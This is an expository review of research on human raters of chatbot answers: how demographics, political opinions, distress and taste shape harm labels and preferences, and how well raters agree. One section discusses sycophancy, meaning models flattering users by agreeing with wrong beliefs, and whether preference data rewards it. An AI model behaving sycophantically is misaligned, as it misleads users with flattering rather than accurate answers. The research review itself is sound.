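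When Li and colleagues let pairs of traits interact instead of treating each trait singly, the explained variance rose to 6.9%. For example, political views made more difference among people with more experience of online abuse, and the factor that combines concern for others with openness had more influence among more educated people. This fits the results from DICES, where race and gender mattered most in combination. But the final model used 24 predictors to describe differences among 100 people, and they did not test it on new raters, so overfitting could account for part of the increase.

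A further model included interactions between rater traits and prompt content. White, straight and liberal raters each gave more weight than others to harm to children, although liberals gave lower harm scores in general. Older raters gave less weight to psychological harm. The largest of these interactions shifted the score by an extra 0.036 standard deviations when the rater's trait and the relevant prompt content were each one standard deviation above average. The whole model explained 30% of the variance, not much more than prompt content alone.

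Few patterns hold across the two datasets. Men gave lower harm scores in PluriHarms, and White men in DICES tended towards "safe" ratings. But among East Asian raters in DICES, women reported fewer problems than men. Neither study had raters compare answers, so it is unknown whether these groups would choose differently between two answers.

### Choices between answers

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to the comparisons that developers use for training. Its 1,500 participants were English speakers born in 75 countries, and they included samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. After completing a survey about their background and values, each participant held up to six conversations with chatbots drawn from 21 language models. The researchers planned two conversations about anything, two about something important to the participant,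 and two about something controversial in their community.

Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, so the ratings give both a score for each answer and a choice among them. Participants received no guidelines on what made an answer good.

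Participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion or region of birth predicted each topic. With the type of conversation held constant, 11% of the coefficients were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people born in the US brought up abortion more than people born in any other region.

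This complicates comparisons of which models people prefer. If one group asks more about abortion, it may favour a model that handles abortion well, even if everyone would judge the same answer alike. Kirk and colleagues limited the problem by using a subset of people with equal numbers of each type of conversation. They then ranked models by how often each beat the others on the same prompt.

The rankings still varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US than overall, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement could be noise, since rankings based on 100 randomly drawn people were also unstable and the top 10 models were close together. Some could also come from differences in topic within each type of conversation.

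Better evidence for differences in judgment comes from clusters of nearly identical questions. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that individuals' preferences still differed when the question was the same, but clusters this small make it hard to tell how much of the difference is related to group membership.

The qualities people said they valued in a model correlated only weakly with what they said had influenced their choices. In the survey, they rated how important it was for a model to be factual, creative or in line with their values, among other qualities. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the models on offer or the task design may have weakened the correlation. A developer who surveys raters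 about their values should not assume that those values determine which answers they reward.

The make-up of the pool could nonetheless change which model won. Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups of people who each picked a model for everyone by choosing the one with the highest average rating in the group. Groups of 100 men from the US sample tended to pick models that the population as a whole liked less than those picked by 100 people from the full sample. Groups of 100 White people picked models that did slightly better with the population on average but worse with people who were not White. No model suited everyone, and even the most popular one in the US was the top choice 45% of the time when shown alongside three others at random, compared with 25% by chance.

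### Why group differences predict individuals poorly

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether a rater's background predicts their labels. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the label a particular person would give a particular text. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received either the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number unique to that rater, or both.

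The study used five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. Only one, DICES-350, involved model outputs. In the others, people rated the intimacy or sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. The pattern was similar across all five, so it does not depend on the one dataset about chatbots.

For raters whose other labels were in the training data, demographics slightly improved predictions of their labels on new texts, and the rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial further gain. This is to be expected, because a model trained on dozens of labels from one person can learn that person's habits directly, including any that go with their background.

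Adding demographics to the text barely improved predictions for raters who were new to the model. Demographics should have helped most with these raters, because an ID number is useless when the model has not seen the rater before.

Orlikowski and colleagues then examined why demographics had helped at all with known raters. Nearly all the gain came from raters whose combination of attributes no one else in the test shared, and there was no consistent gain for raters with common combinations. The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individual raters. For example, if the only Black woman over 60 with a graduate degree rates emails strictly, the model can learn how she rates without learning anything about Black women, older people or graduates. The researchers also mention the possibility that people with rare profiles have had unusual experiences that affect their ratings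 more.

The study doesn't prove that backgrounds are irrelevant. For the DICES task, the model had only 86 raters to learn general patterns from, and a stronger model or one trained on more raters might find some. The four attributes also leave out political views and experience of online abuse, which both predicted harm scores in PluriHarms. Earlier studies also had conflicting results, and in one of them demographics helped more than IDs.

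In Homan and colleagues' analysis, a model with only an offset for each rater and each conversation explained 58.8% of the variance in safety labels. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. The comparison is rough because the second model probably left out the 44 raters who had not reported their race.

In PluriHarms, GPT-4.1 predicted a rater's scores more accurately from that person's other scores than from the whole pool's averages. Li and colleagues gave the model 100 prompts with one rater's scores and asked it to predict that rater's scores on 50 others. Its predictions were off by about 20 points out of 100 on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the pool's average scores and about 23 when it was given a written summary of the rater's apparent values, which it had inferred from the same scores. Even the smallest of these errors is large,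 and raters' own inconsistency probably limits how far any method could reduce it.

A difference between groups can be statistically significant but of little use for predicting an individual's ratings. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each score one prompt for harm. One group averages 63 and the other 57, with a standard deviation of 24 within each group. The standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so a 6-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But group membership accounts for only 1.5% of the variance in scores. A random member of the higher-scoring group gives a higher score than a random member of the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

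More ratings make a group's average more certain without making its members more alike. Inferring a person's view from a group average is called the ecological fallacy, and the agreement figures from DICES show how unsafe it is. Even in the most cohesive group, Latine women, agreement among members was only 0.238, compared with 0.199 between them and everyone else.

The fallacy also applies to striking gaps, such as the one over the lynching tree. Of the 48 Black and White raters, 25 labelled the reply unsafe, so guessing "unsafe" for all of them would be right 52% of the time. Guessing "unsafe" only for the Black raters would be right for 32 of the 48, or 67%. Knowing a rater's race improves the guess, but it is still wrong for one rater in three, even on a conversation that the researchers chose to illustrate disagreement.

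A difference between groups that barely helps to predict one rater's labels can still matter for training, because a reward model learns from the labels of the whole pool. In the invented example, replacing one group with the other would move the prompt's average score by 6 points. It therefore makes sense for a developer to recruit raters from varied backgrounds and check whether the results depend on the mix. But to learn how a particular person judges answers, the developer needs that person's labels, not a guess based on their age, gender and race or the output of a language model playing someone with those attributes.

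### Distress and other temporary states

The same rater may also judge differently from day to day. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that months of stressful or upsetting work could change which answers raters prefer. They expect distressed raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that move sooner to advice.

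If raters under strain tend to prefer comforting answers, that shift would not average out, just as a political imbalance in the pool would not. If 20% of labels come from these raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's overall share rises by 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%.

These numbers are illustrative. The paper, dated September 2026, proposes an audit and contains no measurements of raters. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, who see a lot of violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

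The most direct of their five predictions is that the more distressing content raters see, the more they prefer validating answers. Testing this would require records of what each rater saw and when, which only AI companies and their contractors have. Outsiders could check whether public models are unusually comforting in conversations about trauma or loneliness, but a company might have deliberately trained its model to respond that way.

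## Raters' own opinions and their ratings of political answers

Age, race and gender poorly predict how an individual will rate an answer. The rater's opinion on the issue affects the label more directly, and it can do so in several ways.

If a chatbot argues that the United States should abolish the death penalty, a rater who agrees may score the answer as well reasoned because its conclusion seems right. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop*, include a broader form of this error, the affect heuristic, in a checklist for people who design labelling tasks. In their example, workers judging whether products match a search for "paella pan" are more likely to mark a product as relevant if they like the brand.

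Raters asked whether an answer is slanted may treat their own position as neutral. To a rater who sees abolition as common sense, an answer that recommends it may seem moderate, and one that gives both sides equal space may seem conservative.

An opinion can also affect how closely a rater checks an answer. An opponent of the death penalty might accept a figure for wrongful convictions but look up a figure for deterrence. Even if every error this rater marks is real, they will find more errors in answers they dislike. A rater's opinion can similarly affect which omissions they notice. A supporter of the death penalty is likely to notice that an answer never mentions victims' families, while an opponent may think the same answer is complete.

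### A test with controversial statements

*LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, tests whether crowd workers treat their own position as neutral. For each of ten controversial topics, workers read four opinionated statements, two on each side. Following guidelines with examples, they label each statement "biased" or "neutral", or choose "I don't know". Afterwards, they rate how strongly they agree with a central claim on each topic, such as "Abortion should be legal".

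Hube and colleagues predicted that workers would more often call a statement neutral if they agreed with it. For instance, someone who wants abortion to be illegal would be more likely to label a sentence that calls it murder as neutral. The guidelines explain what counts as biased wording, so workers' own opinions should not affect their labels.

Because workers judge statements from both sides, an analyst can distinguish a shifted neutral point from severity. A severe worker calls statements on both sides biased, while a worker with a shifted neutral point objects mainly to the other side's. Hube and colleagues describe an earlier study by Yano, Resnik and Smith in which conservatives saw more bias at both ends of the political spectrum and moderates saw less, which looks more like severity.

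*LimitBias!* presents the design and the prediction but no results. The same researchers then published *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), which later work on crowdsourcing cites as evidence that such biases can lower label quality.

Hube and colleagues proposed three remedies: balancing the judgments of workers who hold different opinions, making workers aware of their own biases, and giving less weight to strongly biased workers. Reminding workers about bias is the cheapest of these, and it might help those who can tell that they are labeling an answer by whether they agree with it, but workers can't correct for an omission they didn't notice. Giving less weight to strongly biased workers could leave the labels mostly to moderates, who have their own idea of what is neutral.

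Another possible remedy is to ask workers what most other people would answer. This gives them a reason to set their own view aside, but it relies on them knowing what others think, and people often overestimate how many others agree with them. It also produces labels that record guesses about public opinion, which are a poor substitute for labels that apply the developer's guidelines.

### Perceived slant in 24 models

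In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published a much larger study of how Americans perceive slant in chatbots' answers. They collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 people, or about 18 each, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Respondents compared pairs of answers on 30 political topics, drawn from 24 models, without knowing which models had written them. Grimmer told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that the researchers asked which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and in which direction.

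Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies studied, while Democrats saw a milder slant in the models of seven. Respondents perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's. The models of Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output, had the second-strongest perceived slant. On average, respondents' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

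Party affected how much slant people saw, but raters' partisanship can't explain the whole result, because Democrats also saw a left slant. They would have seen none if they had taken their own views as neutral and the models had shared those views. Either the answers were to the left of many Democrats, or many Democrats can recognise a slant towards their own side. Party is too coarse a measure to distinguish these explanations, because Democrats disagree with each other on many of the issues.

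The paired design can also make the two parties look more alike than they are. On an invented scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), suppose a Democrat's neutral point is −2 and a Republican's is +2. If two answers are at −4 and −6, both raters find the one at −6 more biased. If the answers are at −4 and +2, the Democrat finds the one at +2 more biased, and the Republican finds the one at −4 more biased. When most models lean left, most pairs are like the first, so the parties will largely agree on which models are more slanted even though their neutral points differ.

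The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. Respondents saw less slant in the resulting answers, rated them higher for quality and were more willing to consider using the model. The drop in perceived slant was especially clear among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab.

A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw its answer as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral presented strong arguments for both sides and noted the lack of consensus. The two answers also differ in their conclusions and tone, so the comparison can't show whether respondents reacted to the omissions.

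### Slant and preference

Perceived slant differs from preference, since a respondent may recognise that an answer leans left and like it for that reason. Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, compares the two using a later run of the study with models released by late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left slant in three of five models. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher in quality than other respondents did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted answers. But all groups rated answers without a slant much higher than slanted ones.

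Hall concludes that Americans want neutral answers rather than answers that match their own views. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the respondents who rated the answers also judged their slant. If a Democrat likes a mildly left-leaning answer because they agree with it, but mistakes it for neutral, their ratings will look like a preference for neutrality. To rule this out, researchers need to establish each answer's slant independently of the rater's perception.

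In June 2026, the Washington Post tested six chatbots for political slant without asking the public to judge the answers. The Post asked the chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

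The Post labeled the answers itself, according to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong whose author repeated the test with AI judges. The Post had told the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words at a 9th-grade reading level. It also included questions on which the supposed right-wing answer has little support among Republicans, such as whether the US should conquer new territories for resources. Removing these limits and questions greatly reduced the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

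| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's writing instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The choice of judge mattered much less than these conditions. One of the AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the Post's label on 178 of 180 answers, which suggests that the Post's criterion left little room for opinion.

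The results were very different when the AI judges applied a broader criterion to the same answers and looked for any preference for the left. They found such a preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions and in 29.5% of Claude's. An answer can present both sides and still favour one, but judging whether it does requires deciding what counts as neutral, and Hall found that AI judgments of political bias often differ from the public's.

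### Approval when raters' positions are known

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters give higher ratings to answers they agree with. They chose 20 US political issues that depend mainly on values, such as abortion and gun control, and took 200 questions about them from Reddit posts. Five AI models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side.

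Each of the 7,434 US participants stated a position on four issues and read one randomly chosen answer on each. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". The researchers converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows average approval by people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue.

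| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Both sides rated an answer that argued their case 0.27 higher than one that argued against it, which is a large difference. This is an attribute-by-item effect, like the one in the worked example with raters L and R. The two sides were almost equally severe overall, but each added about 0.135 to its own side's answer and subtracted the same amount from the other side's.

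Raters scored balanced answers only 0.06 below answers on their own side and about 0.2 above answers on the opposing side. They gave very low scores in 4% of ratings of balanced answers, compared with 14% for one-sided answers. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for their own side's answer. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

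Raters found an answer that argued only their own side about as fair as a balanced one. On average, their ratings of "This AI response is fair" were no more than 2% lower for the balanced answer. They may have taken their own position as the neutral point, or they may have hardly distinguished between the seven statements they rated. Ratings of all seven were strongly correlated, and Stray and colleagues conclude that they measure a single attitude, "ideologically-motivated approval". Either way, a developer can't keep raters' politics out of a label just by asking "Is it fair?" instead of "Do you approve?".

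The researchers assigned the answers at random, so differences between readers probably don't explain these results. But participants stated their positions just before reading, which may have made them more conscious of their side than raters in an ordinary labelling job would be. They also rated one answer per issue instead of choosing between two, so the averages suggest that many would choose an answer on their own side over a balanced one, but don't show how many.

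The study measures the combined effect of raters' opinions on their approval, which may include checking the other side's claims more closely or noticing its omissions more often. None of this effect is leakage, because the researchers asked participants for their own approval. To measure scrutiny separately, researchers could plant the same kind of factual error in answers on both sides and compare how often raters find it. To measure attention to omissions, they could remove one strong argument at a time and see which raters notice.

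### Belief-matching in preference data

The comparisons used to train reward models rarely include raters' political opinions, but researchers can still check whether raters prefer answers that match the views of the user in the conversation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) checked this in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for their paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

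GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated or implied beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>23</sub>φ<sub>23</sub>)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight in the model, and σ turns the weighted total into a probability. If the answers differ on only one feature and its weight is 0.24, the probability rises from 50% to 56%. That is about the largest effect of any single feature in the data.

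The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

These results don't show that raters preferred answers that matched their own opinions. Anthropic had asked crowd workers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request, so a worker who favoured an answer that fitted the user's beliefs may have been following instructions.

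In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers a persuasive answer that endorsed a user's misconception and another that corrected it. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so persuasive writing is a more likely cause of their mistakes than loyalty to an opinion.

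Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that people's preference for answers that agree with them is weaker and less uniform than the work above might suggest. They used an AI model to grade how far answers agreed with users' claims in three datasets: Anthropic's, which they call HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare two models' answers; and Community Alignment, where people in five countries choose among four answers. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

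| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Some of the preference for agreement was also appropriate, since a good answer should agree with a valid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore reject the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters generally like agreement. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found only slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets.

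Of the three, Chatbot Arena comes closest to testing whether raters reward agreement with themselves, because its voters judge answers to their own requests. Its large gap for invalid moral claims would be expected if voters mistook agreement for quality. But the two answers usually come from different models. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' regression, the analysis does not hold other features constant, so the more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more detailed.

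The small gaps in Community Alignment are weak evidence about political answers because, as Stray and colleagues point out, that dataset has no political prompts. They could not use PRISM for their study either, partly because it does not record participants' positions on the issues they discussed. Developers who collect comparisons of political answers could record these positions by asking raters one question about each issue, preferably after the rating so that the question doesn't influence their choice.

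## How rater variation differs between opinion items and factual items

Most of what people ask chatbots has little to do with politics, but raters still often disagree about the answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons in two datasets.

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), four raters judged each pair, and two of them had a graduate degree in the relevant field. Each rater chose the better answer or called a tie, and said whether any preference was slight or significant. In the other dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), three to five US crowd workers scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues inferred a preference from the difference between the two scores.

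The researchers called a pair of answers divergent if raters preferred different ones and at least one of the preferences was significant. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divergent, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset to draw up ten categories of causes, and three of them then sorted another 50 from each dataset into those categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages for the categories add up to more than 100.

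| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other acts as one | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
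| Complexity | A technical or a simple account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Designing a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | Two ways of challenging a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
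| Errors | A false or broken answer | 14% | 24% |

Raters' values could plausibly explain disagreements about safety, whether to comply, and how to refuse. Together these make up 20% to 41% of the disagreements in MultiPref, depending on how much the categories overlap, but only 4% in HelpSteer2. The difference probably comes from the prompts. MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's harmlessness data, while HelpSteer2 takes nearly all of its prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. HelpSteer2's raters also had instructions to flag unsafe content.

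These figures are only a rough guide to the role of values. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, not by asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately with each other on how to categorize the disagreements (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A rater who dislikes an answer's politics may choose a shorter alternative, and the researchers would then attribute the disagreement to length. None of the ten categories covers an objection to an answer's conclusion on a contested issue. The study shows that most disagreements about ordinary requests have a plausible cause other than politics or morals.

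### Grades of subjectivity

Dividing items into opinion and fact doesn't capture these causes well. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) sorts prompts by whether they have one correct answer or several, and notes that raters can disagree about answers to both kinds. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, instead grade labelling tasks by how much they draw on the rater's own beliefs, using three terms from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein.

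Manifest content is visible on the surface of a text, such as how often the name Susan appears. Latent pattern content, such as what an unclear photograph shows, requires interpretation, but guidelines can define it well. Raters have to draw on their own background and beliefs to label latent projective content, such as whether a remark is sexist. Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement about manifest content as error to remove. For the other two types, they expect some disagreement to be informative and recommend keeping it, though carelessness and unclear instructions still add noise.

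An opinionated text can still be easy to label. Kraus and Kroll give an example in which raters separate factual statements from evaluative religious speech. They expect raters to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a sentence calling Indian religions the most peaceful is evaluative. They expect disagreement over a sentence that pities some men and ends "Bless them!" The sentence about Indian religions is the most opinionated of the three, but raters can classify it without deciding whether they agree with it.

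High agreement can also come from rules that measure the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who defined television violence so precisely that their coders agreed with each other. But the coders put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do.

Raters also disagree about which questions call for an opinion. Kraus and Kroll asked 80 people whether each of 50 questions from PRISM needed a subjective or value-based response. Agreement was low (alpha of 0.21), though the researchers had picked questions on which two automatic filters disagreed, so these were probably harder than most. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a few annotators labelling prompts for language models agreed almost perfectly on a prompt's topic (kappa of 0.96), but less on its political stance (0.76) and on what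 kind of response it called for (0.63). Much of the disagreement came from value-laden questions, which annotators did not consistently treat as requests for an opinion. A developer who wants to send opinion items and factual items to different raters would face the same problem when sorting them.

### Matters of taste

Raters agree very little about literary quality. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven undergraduates in English and psychology compared 60 pairs of stories. Their agreement was highest on which story had more empathy (alpha of 0.19) and near zero on narrative complexity (0.02) and on which story they preferred overall (0.04).

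The researchers argue that the readers had real but different tastes. They point to three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, but this is weak evidence, since seven readers choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 60. They also fitted a separate regression for each reader and found that some readers' overall choices depended more on engagement and authenticity, while others gave weight to many qualities. For six of the seven readers, the kappa between the overall choice and the quality that best matched it was between 0.47 and 0.83.

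That rules out random clicking, but not preferences made up on the spot. Readers answered all six questions about a pair together, so someone who picked a favourite for no particular reason could then have credited it with better qualities. The researchers would have needed to show readers some pairs twice to tell these preferences from real ones. Ghafouri and colleagues' results show why this check matters, since identical greetings received widely varying scores.

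Different weights also can't explain all of the disagreement, because readers disagreed about each quality separately. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) found the same with ordinary chatbot answers in MultiPref, where raters compared each pair overall and on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They predicted that a rater would prefer an answer overall if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This rule picked the wrong winner in 0.6% of 2,707 choices when it used the rater's own judgments on the criteria, and in 28.8% when it used the average of the other three raters' judgments. The gap was similar when one other rater's judgments replaced the average.

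The rule only decides pairs where the criteria don't conflict, so these disagreements are about how the answers compare on the criteria, not how to weigh the criteria. Raters may also have adjusted their judgments on the criteria to fit their overall choice, which would make their own judgments look more predictive than they are. Because the analysis pools the three criteria, it doesn't show whether raters agreed more about truthfulness than about helpfulness.

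Professional experience does not remove such differences. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts in language technology and IT who scored AI-written business proposals on six dimensions. The researchers modified a language model to imitate each expert. On average, the modified model matched the expert's exact score 33% to 36% of the time for technical validity, market size and specificity, but less than 10% for competitive advantage, need validity and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues conclude that judgments are harder to imitate when they depend on values or outside knowledge than when the evidence is in the proposal.

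The results fit that explanation only loosely. Market size is among the easier dimensions, although Lin and colleagues list it as one that often requires outside knowledge and personal judgment. For innovativeness, the model was right 4% of the time, which is worse than random guessing on any scale with 20 points or fewer. The model was probably much more generous or much harsher than the experts, which is a difference in severity. The figures also compare the model with one expert at a time, so they don't measure how much the experts agreed with each other.

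The experts' consistency with their own earlier scores is more informative. When they rescored some proposals after about three months, 37.5% of the scores were the same and the rest had moved by one point. Judging by these percentages, the sample may have been as small as eight scores. The experts also struggled to explain how they scored. When the model was given their written criteria as well as their professional background, it imitated seven of the nine experts less accurately. They wrote the criteria after scoring, so some may have been rationalisations.

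### Agreement about correctness

A fair comparison between opinion and fact should have the same people judge the same answers on both. HelpSteer2 comes close, because its raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 for correctness and four other attributes. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

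| Attribute | Kappa at first | Kappa in the final data | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Raters agreed no more about correctness than about helpfulness. One reason is that they gave nearly the same score for both (a correlation of 0.94). Wrong answers are rarely helpful, but raters may also have based both scores on one overall impression. Another reason is that correctness included completeness. Wang and colleagues derived their guidelines from those for the original dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), under which a correct response must also cover everything the instruction requires. Raters who agree on every fact can therefore still disagree about whether an answer left something out.

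The low kappa for coherence is misleading in a different way. Nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.6 out of 4, so scores varied little and even small disagreements were large compared with the overall spread. A rough calculation from the final data suggests that two raters typically differed by a little under one point on coherence, about the same as on correctness.

Two other studies show a clearer contrast. In one, *LoCar* (2026), people checked in-car assistants' responses. The raters agreed closely on whether a response used the right honorifics and whether it handled a harmful question properly. They agreed less on how well the assistant asked for clarification or reflected on its mistakes, though these were also yes-or-no judgments.

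*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) held more things constant, but it used political documents, not model outputs. The three authors, all doctoral students trained in political science, labelled 100 texts yes or no for each of 14 concepts. Alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and 0.75 for whether a text was about taxes, but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which means agreement was slightly below chance. But they agreed less about whether a text concerned the enforcement of smoking bans (0.22) than about whether it used moral rhetoric (0.46), an exception to the pattern.

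### Why the figures are hard to compare

The table puts some of these figures side by side.

| Source | What raters judged | Raters | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Is this text emotive? | 3 doctoral students | Yes or no | Alpha −0.02 |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Which story is better? | 7 undergraduates | Choice without ties | Alpha 0.04 |
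| Kraus and Kroll | Does this question call for an opinion? | 80 graduates recruited online | Yes, maybe or no | Alpha 0.21 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Which answer is better? | About 200 people recruited online | Choice with strength | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Which answer is more helpful? | About 1,000 US crowd workers | Gap between two scores | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
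| Wang and colleagues, first collection | How correct is this answer? | US crowd workers | 0 to 4 | Weighted kappa 0.47 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Is this negative campaigning? | 3 doctoral students | Yes or no | Alpha 0.87 |
| *Templated or fully synthetic?* | What is this prompt about? | A few annotators | Categories | Kappa 0.96 |

Agreement tends to be higher for questions with clearer answers, but the rows differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap comes from subjectivity.

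Agreement scores also depend on how often each label occurs, as in the earlier example of checking answers for violent content. Nakamura and colleagues' coders matched on 88.7% of labels for "Western dysfunction" (alpha 0.39) and 88.0% for fiscal policy (alpha 0.73). These figures imply that coders said "yes" about a tenth of the time for Western dysfunction and a third of the time for fiscal policy, so chance agreement was much higher for Western dysfunction. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored a model's analyses of court judgments and gave most of them the same high rating. They matched exactly on 64% to 100% of scores, depending on the criterion, but the paper warns that kappa is unstable when most ratings are the same. Factual checks of strong models could have the same problem, because false statements may be rare.

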